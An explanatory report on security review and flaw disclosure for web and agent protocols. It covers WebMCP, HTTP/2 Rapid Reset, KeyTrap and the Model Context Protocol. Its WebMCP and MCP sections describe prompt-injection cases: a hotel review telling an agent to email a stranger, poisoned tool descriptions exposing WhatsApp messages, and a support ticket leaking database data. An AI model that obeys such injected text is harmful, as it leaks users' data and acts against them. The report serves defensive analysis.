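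Thomson and Schinazi advise measuring how many systems a change will exclude and preparing a migration plan for those that need time. The browser makers did both for TLS 1.0 and 1.1 and gave about 18 months' notice. Even so, after Mozilla disabled the old versions in Firefox in March 2020, it turned them back on because some government websites with COVID-19 information still depended on them. It disabled them again that summer.

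## Security review of web features at W3C, from battery status to WebMCP

An unsafe feature is easiest to remove before any hospital scanner or government website depends on it, so the IETF and W3C both ask specification writers to look for possible attacks before publishing.

### The IETF's security section

Every RFC must include a "Security Considerations" section. For years, many authors wrote only that their document did not discuss security. In 2003, Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver set a higher standard in RFC 3552, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. Authors must assume that an attacker controls the network and can read, alter, delete, insert or replay any message. They must state which attacks the protocol prevents, which are out of scope and why, and what risk remains for users.

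Volunteers from the IETF's security directorate read most drafts before approval. If a member of the IESG finds a draft's security considerations section inadequate, they can enter an objection called a DISCUSS, which keeps the draft from becoming an RFC until it is resolved. But the section can cover only the threats that its authors and reviewers foresee, and nobody reviewing the specification for language tags in 1999 would have thought of language models.

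RFC 3552 also assumes that attackers haven't compromised the computers at either end of a connection, because a protocol can do little to help once they have. Prompt injection doesn't fit this assumption well, because the malicious text can arrive over an encrypted connection from the right server, and the harm begins when the model at the receiving end acts on it. In 2023, Fernando Gont and Iván Arce updated the guidelines with RFC 9416, which didn't change the assumption about the two ends. It requires protocol authors to assess the temporary numbers that protocols use to identify things like packets and sessions, because predictable numbers had caused similar flaws for decades.

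### W3C's questionnaire

W3C gives specification authors a *Self-Review Questionnaire: Security and Privacy*. It asks what information a feature exposes to websites, whether that is the minimum the feature needs, whether websites gain access to a device's sensors, and how the feature behaves in private browsing. The authors answer the questions themselves, and their answers go to W3C's privacy and security groups and its Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which examines how a proposed feature fits with the rest of the web.

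Authors have some freedom in how they interpret the questions. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records a group completing the questionnaire for WebMCP, a proposed browser interface through which a web page offers tools to AI agents. The question about sensors was awkward because an agent could tell a website anything it knows about the user's device. Johann Hofmann of Google was happy to answer "no" with a note that browsers can already expose such information, and he wanted to avoid making this look like a new problem. The answer is defensible, but a reviewer who read only the "no" would miss most of the discussion.

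No single answer disqualifies a feature. Before a working group can invite implementers to test a stable version of a future W3C standard, it has to show evidence of wide review and address the issues reviewers raised. A dissatisfied reviewer can also file a Formal Objection. However, many new features start in community groups, which anyone can join and which publish drafts outside the standards track. W3C's process does not require them to seek wide review.

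The TAG sometimes closes a review while problems remain. Appelquist (2020) explained one such decision by saying the working group should now deal with the remaining privacy issues. Guy (2024) closed another review as "satisfied with concerns" and asked for fixes before the specification became a standard. In W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public record of its WebMCP review, TAG member Marcos Cáceres recalled a group that noticed "satisfied" in that label and ignored the "concerns".

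### A battery reading that could identify people

W3C's Battery Status API let a web page see how much charge a device had left and how long the battery would last. An email site could check for new messages less often when the battery was low, or save a draft before the device shut down. The 2012 version of the specification said this information had minimal impact on privacy, so browsers could give it to any page without asking the user.

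In *The Leaking Battery* (2015), Łukasz Olejnik, Gunes Acar, Claude Castelluccia and Claudia Diaz showed that this was a mistake. Suppose someone visits a news site and then a shop, and both pages load a script from the same advertising company. On each page, the script reads a charge of 43% and 5,815 seconds of battery life left. The two numbers have about 14 million possible combinations, and a reading could stay the same for about 30 seconds. If the same combination appears twice within a few seconds, both visits probably came from the same device. The company could link the visits even if the user had deleted their cookies in between.

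Firefox on Linux exposed even more, because it reported the charge with so many decimal places that a script could calculate the battery's total capacity. Capacity changes slowly, so an unusual value, such as that of a worn battery, could identify a device for much longer than 30 seconds. Olejnik and his colleagues proposed rounding the charge, and Firefox did so. Rounding did not hinder honest websites, because no email site needs the charge to more than a few digits.

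The next year, Steven Englehardt and Arvind Narayanan published *Online Tracking*, a study of the million most popular websites. They found two scripts that combined battery readings with other details to identify devices. This confirmed that the danger was real, though not that abuse was widespread. Few websites had a good use for the feature. Firefox stopped giving web pages access to it in March 2017. The developers of WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, also removed their code for it. Chrome kept the feature but later limited it to encrypted pages.

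The designers of the Battery Status API considered privacy but reached the wrong conclusion. A single battery reading on one website reveals little. The risk came from a script that could compare readings across websites, and a reviewer examining the feature on its own might miss that risk.

### A safer default for links

Browser makers repaired another unsafe feature without removing it. When a link opened a new tab, the new page could send the original tab to a different address. Suppose someone clicks a link in a webmail message. While they read the new page, its script replaces the webmail tab with a fake login page. When they return, they assume their session has expired and type their password.

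Web developers could prevent this by adding the word "noopener" to a link, but they had to know about the danger and remember to add it every time. Browser makers maintain the HTML Standard through WHATWG, an organisation separate from W3C, and in 2019 they reversed the default. A link that uses the ordinary instruction to open a new tab no longer gives the new page access to the old one, unless the developer adds "opener". Safari adopted the rule in 2019, Firefox in 2020 and Chrome in 2021.

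The change made old websites safer without any work by their owners, and the few that needed the connection could restore it with one word. A new default works well when most people never needed the dangerous behaviour. A different default would have been less useful for the battery feature, because any page that needed the reading could also leak it.

### What a web page offers an agent

WebMCP lets a web page offer functions that an AI agent can call directly. Without it, an agent that books a hotel has to read the page's code or take screenshots, then work out where to click. Engineers from Google and Microsoft edit the specification in W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group. WebMCP borrows the idea of a tool from the Model Context Protocol but doesn't use that protocol's messages, and the TAG has suggested renaming it something like "Tools" to avoid confusion.

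InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* shows two ways to create a tool. The declarative method adds a name and description to an existing HTML form. The imperative method uses a script, which can do things that a form can't, such as adding a layer to a picture. A hotel site might use a script to register a tool with these parts:

- **Name:** get_reviews.
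- **Description:** "Returns recent guest reviews of a hotel."
- **Input format:** the hotel's number, which is required.
- **Function:** the code that fetches the reviews.
- **Hints:** optional labels, such as one stating that the tool only reads data.

When the user asks whether the hotel is quiet, the agent's model receives the tool's name, description and input format and calls the tool with the hotel's number. The browser runs the function inside the page and returns the reviews to the model. The model has to select the tool by its description, which may not match what the code does.

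The function runs in a page where the user may already be logged in, so it can place an order or post a comment in their name. Using the existing login was part of the original attraction. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group traces the idea partly to Alex Nahas, an engineer at Amazon, who realised that existing browser logins could solve an authorisation problem with the company's MCP tools.

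A malicious page gains little by misusing its own functions, because its scripts could already run them without an agent. The greater danger is that the agent may have information from other websites and be able to act on them.

### Where untrusted text enters

On 10 November 2025, Victor Huang of Microsoft presented the W3C group with a list of threats. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) describes a weather tool whose name contains an instruction to reveal the user's location. An attacker can also put such an instruction in a tool's description, as in the Model Context Protocol.

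A trustworthy site can also pass on an attack in a tool's output. On the hotel site, a guest could write a review containing an instruction for any AI agent to open the user's email and send a message to a stranger. Although the site's developer did nothing malicious, the tool, working correctly, returns that instruction to the agent's model along with the other reviews.

Huang also considered the reverse attack, in which text sent through a tool misleads a model the website itself uses. At the group's December meeting, Hofmann wanted to exclude these attacks from WebMCP's threat model and perhaps mention them in a note. This is reasonable because an attacker can send the same text through an ordinary form.

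A tool can also collect private information without any hidden instruction. Huang gives the example of a shop whose tool asks for a dress size and a price, but also for age, pregnancy and location. A person would probably wonder why a shop needed to know these things, but a helpful agent that already has the answers might fill them in. Even a tool built in good faith can cause trouble if its name is ambiguous. An agent might call "finalizeCart" to show the user their cart and accidentally buy everything in it.

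### A preview before a threat model

Huang ended his slides by asking which of these problems WebMCP should handle and which it should leave to agents. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025), the group had added a document by Huang on security and privacy to its files by 11 December, and he thought they had identified 70–80% of the threats.

Permission was harder to settle. Hofmann suggested the specification could use MUST to require agents to get the user's consent, but he didn't think web specifications should dictate what a browser's prompt looks like. Other members worried that a malicious site could put its own text in an official-looking prompt. Huang noted that sites could change their tools while the page was open, so nobody could check them in advance.

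On 9 February 2026, Chromium's *Ready for Developer Testing* (2026) announced a trial version of WebMCP in Chrome 146. Tom Jones replied 36 minutes later that there had been no security review, judging by the group's introductory document. Elsewhere, Jones quoted the document's whole security section, which said little more than that security would need attention. Hofmann answered that the group discussed security every two weeks and had described the risks in a separate document. He stressed that this was an early prototype for developers, not a plan to release the feature to everyone.

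Di Maio (2026) examined the draft specification dated 27 February. Its security section contained only a note linking to the separate document, and its accessibility section was empty. Companies were already selling "Agent Readiness" assessments and security scanners for WebMCP. Di Maio pointed out that no product could show that a website complied with the specification's security rules when it had none. The criticism was fair, although the group had done more work than the security section showed. Huang's document could warn developers, but it set no requirements.

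The group had added a security section by June, but it was slower to write a threat model, which sets out who might attack and what needs protection. In April, W3C's security specialists considered working out the group's assumptions from its existing text. In May, Dominic Farolino of Google, one of the specification's editors, said the threat model "exists in our heads". According to W3C's minutes, a draft existed by 20 August.

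Meanwhile, Chrome 149 had begun an origin trial, which lets ordinary websites use an experimental feature with their visitors. The formal TAG review started in June, four months after the first preview. Cáceres opened the request before the group was ready, leaving the box for the security questionnaire unticked. Two weeks later, Farolino (2026) asked him to add a link to the answers.

### The untrusted content hint

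On 9 June, Google Chrome (2026) advised developers of WebMCP tools to add a label called untrustedContentHint to any tool that returns text from users or other outside sources. The hotel site would add it to get_reviews, because any past guest can write a review.

In separate advice for agent developers, Google Chrome explains how to use the label. The agent should mark the tool's output as untrusted before giving it to the model, and the developer's instructions should tell the model to treat marked text as data. A developer can put special tags around the text, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag may be able to make the rest of the text look trusted. Converting the text to base64 prevents this but makes the text longer. Neither method guarantees protection, because the model still reads the text.

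The hint also depends on the website to include it. A malicious site will leave it out, and an honest developer may forget it. Chrome's sample agent instructions avoid this problem by treating all WebMCP output as untrusted, with or without the hint. This is safer, but it means the hint adds little for the model.

The hint could be more useful to the software around the model. After an agent reads the hotel reviews, for example, that software could require the user's approval before the agent sends an email or uses another website. This rule would work even if a review fooled the model. Applying it after every tool call would be too disruptive, so a hint that marks the riskier tools could help. But an agent could safely use the hint only to add restrictions. If it relaxed its usual precautions when the hint was missing, an attacker would omit the hint.

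Chrome advises agents to assume that a tool changes something, and may need the user's confirmation, unless its description or a read-only hint clearly indicates otherwise. A malicious website controls both the description and the hint, so it can label a tool as read-only even if the tool sends the user's details to a stranger.

A further hint marks actions with serious consequences. When the group discussed it in May, Hofmann said that a user can take back a draft email but not a sent one. A calendar invitation is in between, because the user can delete it after other people have seen it. Farolino suggested explaining such details in the tool's description. Hofmann objected that the hint was not meant for the model, because the group trusted the model less than the software that decides which tools the model can use.

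Some protections don't depend on a model's judgement. By default, the browser prevents other websites from seeing or calling a page's tools, though the page's developer can list exceptions. An agent's developer can also restrict the agent to websites relevant to the task. The agent then can't open the user's email, even if it tries to follow the hotel review's instruction to do so.

### Whether prompt injection is the agent's job

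When Google introduced the preview, its developer Andre Cipriani Bandarra said that each AI agent, not WebMCP, was responsible for preventing prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *Google's WebMCP moves the web closer to becoming a structured database*. Farolino defended a similar position at a meeting with the TAG on 5 August, arguing that agents already use websites without WebMCP and that a careless one could type someone's Social Security number into a pizza order. Farolino added that no browser interface can stop an agent from reading an email and putting private details into the wrong website, and that the problem would remain if W3C tied the solution to WebMCP and then rejected WebMCP.

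Sarah Drasner, also of Google, argued that WebMCP improves on current practice, because agents already collect information from whole pages and face prompt injection anyway. Idan Levin, whose company publishes a WebMCP benchmark, made the related point in the TAG's public discussion that an agent that calls a tool may need to read less of the page, which leaves fewer places for an attacker to hide instructions. In the benchmark, agents without WebMCP used about 5–10 times as many tokens and took 4–5 times as long. But it measured cost, speed and completed tasks, so it doesn't show that agents with WebMCP are harder to attack. If an agent reads the page's tools as well as the page, it has more untrusted text to deal with.

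Matthew Atkinson, a TAG member, thought adding WebMCP to the web platform would make things worse if the security problems remained unresolved. Agents may already use websites, but a browser feature encourages every website to build for them. Lola Odelola, another member, said that existing industry practice was not enough reason to create a standard and that users' safety came before developers' convenience.

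WebKit's developers opposed WebMCP outright. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes their argument that if agents struggle with a page, its author should improve the HTML and the ARIA labels that describe the page to screen readers. This would help people as well as agents. According to *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* (hidde.blog), they also objected that a model would still have to trust a tool's description. The specification states that a tool might not do what its description says.

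Better HTML wouldn't solve prompt injection, because an agent can read a malicious review just as easily in a well-built page. ARIA labels could also become less useful to people who rely on assistive technology if developers started writing them for agents. The WebMCP group rejected that use of ARIA in 2025 for this reason, and Atkinson said developers were already doing it. WebKit's stronger point is that people can see and check a normal page, but only the agent reads the description that WebMCP adds.

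Farolino is right that WebMCP can't make an agent safe. The agent's developer decides which accounts it can use, what it remembers from other websites and when it asks for confirmation. But the agent can't easily tell which parts of a tool's output came from the hotel and which from its guests. The website has this information and needs a standard way to pass it to the agent. WebMCP's designers have already accepted some responsibility for agent safety by including the untrusted content hint.

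Leaving the rest to agents also assumes that their developers can do it well. Google and Microsoft, which employ WebMCP's editors, build agents and have large security teams. Hofmann told the group in May that simpler agents from smaller developers should be able to comply too. Those developers would benefit most from clear requirements, such as treating all tool output as untrusted and getting consent before certain actions. Browser makers decided that a safe default was better even though web developers had been able to add "noopener" to their links for years.

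WebMCP lets a page pause a tool and ask the user to confirm an action. This is useful for an honest shop, but a malicious page can skip the question or keep asking until the user gives in. A consent requirement therefore has to apply to the agent or browser.

### The TAG's unfinished review

The TAG disagreed about whether agents should have a separate set of tools. Christian Liebel supported the proposal, while Cáceres, who had also contributed to WebKit's position, worried that developers would tailor their tools to particular models. Some members wanted WebMCP to start with HTML forms, because they are more predictable and users can see them. Farolino replied that websites in Chrome's trial had registered tools through scripts about 172 million times and through HTML forms only about 20,000 times. This suggests that developers prefer scripts, but a few large companies could account for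 much of the difference, and the figures don't measure which method is safer.

In September, Odelola pointed to a complaint from Nick Doty, who chairs a W3C privacy group, that WebMCP's specification listed some security and privacy problems without mitigations. On 9 October, Farolino asked the TAG to delay its position until Mozilla had updated its own and the community had met later that month. Mozilla had shown interest in WebMCP, and the editors were changing the design in response to its feedback.

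On 26 October, Liebel published the TAG's current thinking and said it was not a final decision. The TAG acknowledged that WebMCP could make agents faster and more reliable, but warned that some functions might become available only to agents, leaving out people who use a website directly, including those who rely on screen readers. It said its members' concerns "ought to be addressed before WebMCP ships", though the members hadn't agreed how much each concern mattered.

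The comment says little about prompt injection. The TAG plans to discuss the security, privacy and identity problems of AI agents in a separate document, which will also apply to WebMCP. The TAG thus partly accepts Farolino's argument that the problems are broader than one interface. The risk is that the separate document will give general advice while WebMCP's own requirements stay weak.

The TAG can't stop Chrome from releasing WebMCP, and websites have already started to build on it. Yoav Weiss told the TAG in August that he was deploying it on many Shopify storefronts, with tools to search for products and manage orders.

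## Reporting and coordinated repair of flaws in a specification

Reviewers miss some flaws, and by the time someone finds one in a published specification, dozens of products may contain it. The usual way of reporting a security flaw is designed for one product with one owner.

### The usual route

Suppose a researcher discovers that a photo-sharing app shows private albums to anyone who changes a number in the web address. The researcher writes to the company's security team, which confirms the flaw and starts on a fix. The flaw gets a CVE number so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. Few other people know about it until the company releases a patch and both sides publish the details on an agreed date.

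The first step, reporting the flaw, can fail because researchers often lack a proper channel, as Foudil and Shafranovich (2022) observe in *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure*. They define a standard file, security.txt, in which an organisation can publish its contact details for such reports.

No single company can confirm and patch a flaw in a specification. Whoever finds it has to work out who has implemented the specification, and the standards body may not know either, because nobody needs its permission to implement it. Each developer decides separately whether its product is affected, and the first to release a fix may reveal the flaw in all the other products. The specification is also hard to correct without disclosing the flaw, because most standards bodies make revisions in public.

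### The IETF's procedure and the coordination centres

In October 2020, the IESG asked for comments on its guidance for people who find flaws in a specification (IETF, *Call for Community Feedback*, 2020). Under the IETF's current published procedure, a report normally goes to an open mailing list. If the working group behind an RFC is still active, its members examine the problem there and choose a remedy. They can correct a small mistake with an erratum, a published correction that must not change what the IETF meant when it approved the RFC. Anything larger needs a new or updated RFC. If the group has closed, the area directors, who oversee the IETF's work in each field, can start a new group or sponsor an update themselves.

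The IETF is unlikely to act on a flaw in a Historic RFC, so a report about the 1999 language tags would probably result in no action, even though software still passes the tag characters to language models.

Finders who don't know which list to use can write to a private address, with encryption if they wish. The security area directors read these messages and do their best to act on them. They may forward a report to a public list, though they will remove the finder's details on request. The procedure sets no period of secrecy. The IETF also has no formal way to reach the companies and volunteers who implement its protocols, so a finder who follows the procedure may not have warned any product's developers.

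Coordination centres take reports of flaws and coordinate the response among vendors. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which ran the private discussion board for Trojan Source. According to CERT/CC's *Request Guidelines*, someone reporting a flaw fills in a form and usually hears back within 24 to 48 hours, though the centre may take longer to decide on the request. When a case involves many vendors, CERT/CC collects a statement from each on whether its products are affected and publishes the statements together.

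### HTTP/2 Rapid Reset

HTTP/2 lets a browser make many requests to a website over one connection. Each request has its own stream, and a server typically allows 100 open streams at a time. If someone scrolls past a picture before it loads, the browser can cancel the request with a reset message. The stream immediately stops counting towards the limit, so the browser can open another.

If an HTTP/2 server allows 100 open streams at a time, a malicious client can open 100, cancel them all, and repeat this without waiting for an answer or exceeding the limit. The server has often passed each request to another machine before it reads the cancellation, so work on cancelled requests piles up. Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023) describes a test in which one packet held 525 requests to a server with a limit of 100, and the server did not register a violation.

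The attacks began on 25 August 2023. Cloudflare, which protects websites from floods of traffic, measured a peak of 201 million requests per second from only about 20,000 machines, or roughly 10,000 from each. Kiner and April (2023), in *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date*, report a peak of 398 million, compared with a record of 46 million the year before. Amazon's peak was 155 million, according to Security Affairs' *New ‘HTTP/2 Rapid Reset’ technique behind record-breaking DDoS attacks*.

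These three companies coordinated the response. They protected their own networks first and alerted the developers of web server software. They published on 10 October, 46 days after the attacks began, when some of those developers were still working on patches.

One of Cloudflare's emergency measures shows how a hurried repair can go wrong. The company reduced its limit to 64 streams. The specification recommends a limit of at least 100, and many browsers assume that number without waiting for the server to send its own. On a page with many pictures, a browser would send 100 requests immediately. Cloudflare's servers rejected 36 of them, treated the rejections as a sign of abuse and closed the connection, so the page failed to load. Cloudflare then changed the limit to 100. A specialist in browser behaviour might have foreseen this, which is a reason to tell some of a specification's experts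 about a flaw early, while it is still secret.

After publication, the IETF's HTTP group debated whether to change the specification, and possible changes included the recommended limit. Tarreau (2023) pointed out that an erratum was the quick way to alter an RFC, but that this RFC contained no error. Roy Fielding, one of HTTP's original designers, saw no need to change the protocol. Fielding (2023) argued that a server can always limit its service to a client that misbehaves, and that many HTTP/2 servers were already prepared. He called the single CVE number for the whole protocol "completely irresponsible", because people were now asking every HTTP project to fix a flaw that many had never had. A participant in the thread *Prague side meeting* agreed that servers can limit their service, but noted that they must process HTTP/2 messages in order, which limits their control.

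*Using HTTP/3 Stream Limits in HTTP/2* (Thomson and Pardue, 2023) proposed a remedy in November. HTTP/2 numbers its streams, and under the proposal the server would tell the client the highest stream number it could use. A client that opened and cancelled all its permitted streams would have to wait until the server raised the limit. QUIC, the transport protocol beneath HTTP/3, already works this way. But the new message would be optional, so an attacker could decline to use it. When Thomson (2023) sent the draft to the group, he said he was not claiming that it fixed the problem. The draft expired in May 2024, and the specification was not changed.

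### The 2025 successor

In the expired draft, Thomson and Pardue had warned that a client could also break HTTP/2's rules on purpose so that the server would reset the stream. The effect on the limit is the same. Some developers had responded to Rapid Reset by counting only the resets that clients sent, so their servers remained vulnerable to this second method.

In 2025, Gal Bar Nahum, Anat Bremler-Barr and Yaniv Harel of Tel Aviv University reported an attack they named MadeYouReset. An individual's public draft had described the idea about 18 months earlier. The IETF had no duty to follow up the draft and no means of telling server developers to check their code against it.

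This time researchers found the flaw, and nobody had seen a live attack. They reported it through the bug bounty programme of Akamai, another company that carries web traffic, while CERT/CC coordinated the wider response, according to Akamai's *A Coordinated Response to MadeYouReset HTTP/2 Protocol Attacks*. The earliest vendor statement that CERT/CC lists is from 28 May, and the researchers published on 13 August, so the flaw stayed secret for at least 77 days.

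Fastly, a content delivery company, had its fix running across its network by 2 June. Varnish Software patched the commercial version of its web cache on 19 June but released the fix for the free version only on 13 August, so users of the free version waited almost eight weeks longer. Releasing that fix earlier could have exposed the flaw, because the free version is open source and anyone can compare two releases to see what changed. Envoy and the Go programming language needed no patch, according to their developers, because their defences against Rapid Reset also covered the new attack.

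CERT/CC's note lists seven CVE numbers, one for the general problem and six that vendors assigned for their own products. That partly answers Fielding's complaint, but it misleads customers who search only for the general number, because the note lists Red Hat as not affected under that number and affected under four of the others.

The list of vendors also includes the IETF's HTTP group, marked "Not Affected". In its statement of 12 June, the group called MadeYouReset an implementation issue and said no inherent flaw prevented servers from defending themselves. *MadeYouReset* (Forster, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) quotes the relevant advice from the HTTP/2 specification, that implementations "SHOULD track the use of these features and set limits on their use."

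The group is right that a server can follow the specification and stay safe, as Envoy and Go did. But the specification's list of features open to abuse didn't explicitly mention cancellation, as Thomson and Pardue acknowledged, and many experienced teams made the same mistake twice. Fielding wanted the group to write a detailed explanation of such attacks and their remedies. That would have taken less work than a new protocol feature, and might have led more developers to check for server resets before 2025.

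### KeyTrap

The KeyTrap attack exploited behaviour that a standard required. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into a numerical address, and a computer called a resolver looks up the answer. DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that the resolver can detect a forged answer. Each signature comes with a short number, the key tag, that indicates which of the domain's public keys will verify it. Two keys can have the same tag by chance. When that happens, RFC 4035, which is part of the DNSSEC standard, requires the resolver to try each matching key until one works or none are left.

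Elias Heftrig, Haya Schulmann, Niklas Vogel and Michael Waidner, of the German research centre ATHENE, described the attack in *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (2024). An attacker sets up a domain with many keys that share one tag and many signatures that match none of them, then only has to make a resolver look up one name in that domain. With 100 keys and 100 signatures, the resolver performs 10,000 slow calculations before it gives up. A single response could occupy some resolver software for up to 16 hours, during which it might fail to answer anyone else.

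The researchers began warning developers and large DNS operators in November 2023 and worked with them privately on patches. The flaw stayed secret for about three months, until the researchers published on 13 February 2024. Operators of large public resolvers could protect their services before then. The developers of BIND, Unbound and other widely used resolver programs released their fixes on the day of publication.

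The fixes limit how many failed checks a resolver will make, which departs from the literal rule in RFC 4035, and the developers made them without waiting for the IETF to change that rule. This was safe because legitimate domains rarely have more than a couple of keys with the same tag, so almost no genuine lookup reaches the limit.

### What a flaw in an agent protocol would need

Suppose a protocol for AI agents requires a client to repeat a tool call whenever the connection breaks before the answer arrives, but gives the server no way to recognise the repeat. An attacker who can interrupt the connection could make an agent pay for the same order several times. A client could stop repeating calls, but it would break the rule, and legitimate calls would fail on a poor connection. A proper repair would give each call a unique number that every client would have to send and every server would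 have to check.

The finder first needs a private address for reporting flaws in the specification itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project accepts private reports through GitHub, the site that hosts its code, for both the specification and its official software development kits, which developers use to build MCP products. It asks finders not to report flaws in public, whereas the IETF usually prefers a public list. A finder who has filed a report but can't reach the right maintainer can turn to MCP's Security Interest Group. According to the project, anyone can join that group, and its discussions take place on the chat service Discord, so a finder should ask there for a contact without describing the flaw.

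Next, someone has to tell the main implementers. When a report reaches the maintainers of one official MCP kit, they check whether the other kits have the same flaw and try to release all the fixes together. Fixes for the repeated payment would reach every developer who uses an official kit and keeps it up to date. They would not reach companies that wrote their own clients from the specification, and the policy has no list of them. CERT/CC could help find the larger ones.

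An identifier is easy to get because GitHub can assign CVE numbers to flaws in projects it hosts. In this example, one number for the protocol would be right, since any client that followed the rule would be unsafe. For a flaw like MadeYouReset, each affected product would also need its own number.

The last requirement is authority to publish an urgent change. If the cause is a defect in the MCP specification, the maintainers who received the report discuss it with the specification's maintainers. The project's summary of its policy gives no deadline for this discussion and no faster route to a new version. Speed matters less if the kits' developers can ship a safe workaround first, as the DNS developers did. An MCP kit could stop repeating calls that spend money while the specification's maintainers design the unique number.

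MCP's policy also excludes some behaviour that the project considers intentional. An application can start an MCP server as a program on the same computer and exchange messages with it over a channel called stdio. If a report shows only that one side can crash or overload the other through this channel, the project treats it as an ordinary bug and asks the finder to file it publicly. This is reasonable up to a point, because a malicious program that is already running can do worse than crash another program. But when a flaw lies between design and implementation, the people who wrote the design decide whether it counts as a vulnerability.

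The *Security Policy* for the Model Context Protocol's example servers describes them as educational examples, not production-ready products, and says the project accepts no vulnerability reports about them. Developers learn by copying examples, so a mistake in one could spread to many real servers.

A2A, the protocol for messages between agents, has a less clear route for reporting flaws. On GitHub, the security page of its official kit for Microsoft's .NET platform shows A2A's *Security Guide*, which is useful to developers, who must handle logins, traffic limits and protection against prompt injection themselves. But the guide gives no address for reporting a flaw in the kit or the protocol. A2A belongs to the Linux Foundation. Under the foundation's disclosure policy, as OpenSSF applies it to its own projects, people who find a flaw should report it directly to the project, preferably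 through GitHub's private reporting. Someone who knows this can probably reach a person at A2A, but one sentence at the top of the guide saying where to report flaws would make the search unnecessary.

The same page lists no published security advisories, perhaps because nobody has found a serious flaw in the kit or because nobody has yet taken one through the process. Meetings of A2A's technical steering committee are meant to be open to the public, so its members would need a private way to approve an urgent fix for the repeated payment before attackers heard of it.

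### How long to keep the secret

Secrecy gives developers time to prepare a fix before attackers know what to look for. It worked well for KeyTrap and MadeYouReset, where researchers found the flaws and a fairly small number of programs handled most of the traffic. Akamai describes a similar success with QUIC. Marten Seemann, who develops a QUIC library, found possible attacks on the protocol and privately told many other implementers. Each confirmed that its software was safe or prepared a patch before he published.

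The case for delaying disclosure is weaker when attackers already have the method. In *HTTP/2 Zero-Day vulnerability results in record-breaking DDoS attacks*, Bourzikas explains that Cloudflare restricted the details of Rapid Reset to give as many security vendors as possible time to react, and expected a race between patches and new attacks after publication. The delay held back imitators, but for 46 days the operator of a small web server could have been attacked without knowing how or why. Bourzikas advised operators to turn off HTTP/2 as a last resort. If small operators had been told in August, they could have done that without a patch.

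Secrecy also becomes harder to keep as more people know. If a project warned 300 developers, and each independently had a 1% chance of leaking the news, at least one leak would be about 95% likely. Leaving most of them out reduces this risk, but then they learn of the flaw on the same day as the attackers. Some will be slow even to check whether they are affected. Digi International, which makes network equipment, told CERT/CC in March 2026 that its products were not affected by MadeYouReset, seven months after the flaw was published.

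A single developer can write an MCP server in an afternoon, so agent protocols have too many small implementers to warn them all privately. The maintainers of the official software development kits and the companies behind the largest AI applications are few enough to keep a flaw secret for some weeks, and their updates would protect many of the small implementers' users. The finder should set the publication date at the start and bring it forward if attacks begin. Small developers need something they can do on the day of publication. In the example of the repeated payment, they could switch off purchases until they had installed the new version.

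## What can be attacked through the Model Context Protocol

Attacks through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) exploit weaknesses in the specification, in the software that implements it and in language models.

### One request from start to finish

The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server offers tools, which might look up the weather or search a company's files. The host runs a separate client for each server to handle the connection. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a weather tool. If a user asks how warm it is in New York, the request goes through these steps:

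1. The client asks the weather server for its tool list.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool. This one has the name get_weather, the description "Get current weather information for a location", and an input format that requires a location, described as "City name or zip code".
3. The host gives the definition to the language model together with the user's question.
4. The model chooses get_weather and fills in "New York". The host may ask the user to approve the call.
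5. The client sends the call to the server, which returns a temperature of 72°F and partly cloudy skies.
6. The host adds this result to the conversation, and the model uses it to answer the user.

A stranger's text can reach the model in step 3, through the description of the tool or its inputs, and in step 6, through the result or an error message. The author of that text isn't always the server's developer. For example, a tool that searches email can return text from anyone who has written to the user. Servers can also supply documents and ready-made prompts, which may contain a stranger's text too.

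According to the Model Context Protocol's description of its architecture, a server should not see the whole conversation or look into other servers. But the model receives the tool descriptions from all the servers together. A weather server can't open the user's email, but its tool description can contain instructions for the model to open it with another server's tool.

### Poisoned descriptions and later changes

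Tool poisoning means putting instructions for the model into a tool's definition. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an assessment by the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a host that already used a trusted WhatsApp server. The description of a tool on the malicious server led the agent to expose the user's messages without the user's approval.

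The specification causes part of the problem because it lets a server write a tool description of any length and gives software no way to separate statements about the tool from instructions to the model. It warns hosts to treat descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but a host can't simply withhold a description, because the model needs it to choose a tool. The rest of the problem is that the model follows instructions unrelated to the user's question.

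In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it later. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, explains that this works because a user approves a server once, and the protocol doesn't require the host to ask again when a definition changes. A server SHOULD announce changes to its tool list, but the announcement only tells the client that its copy is out of date, and an attacker can choose not to send it. Rashidi tried eight ways of getting an attacker's text to the model, and the protocol didn't require a new approval for any of them.

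Users may approve a tool without seeing its full description, because a host can shorten the text or fail to display hidden characters. The tool's definition may also change after they approve it. A careful developer can display definitions in full and compare new versions with old ones, but the specification doesn't require either.

### Names, results, permissions and code

Two servers can each offer a tool called "search", because the MCP specification calls for unique names only within one server. It says clients SHOULD tell such tools apart, for instance by adding a server identifier to each name. The server's own name isn't a reliable identifier, because two servers can share that too. If a client doesn't tell the tools apart, this ambiguity in the specification could send a search meant for confidential company files to a stranger's server.

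Malicious text in a tool's result is harder to blame on MCP. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) describes a demonstration with the database service Supabase, in which instructions in a customer's support ticket could make a developer's AI tool reveal private data. The failure was in the model, and an agent that read the ticket without MCP could have failed the same way. The specification requires servers to sanitise tool outputs, but nobody can check whether a server complies because the specification includes no test for whether text is safe.

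How much harm the text can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. TechInformed reports a demonstration in which a malicious public bug report on GitHub could lead an agent to copy private code into a public proposal. The NSA points to the blanket access users give GitHub's MCP server, which covers both public and private projects. This is mainly an implementation fault, because a server can request less access. The NSA adds that MCP has no built-in way to exchange detailed permissions when a connection starts.

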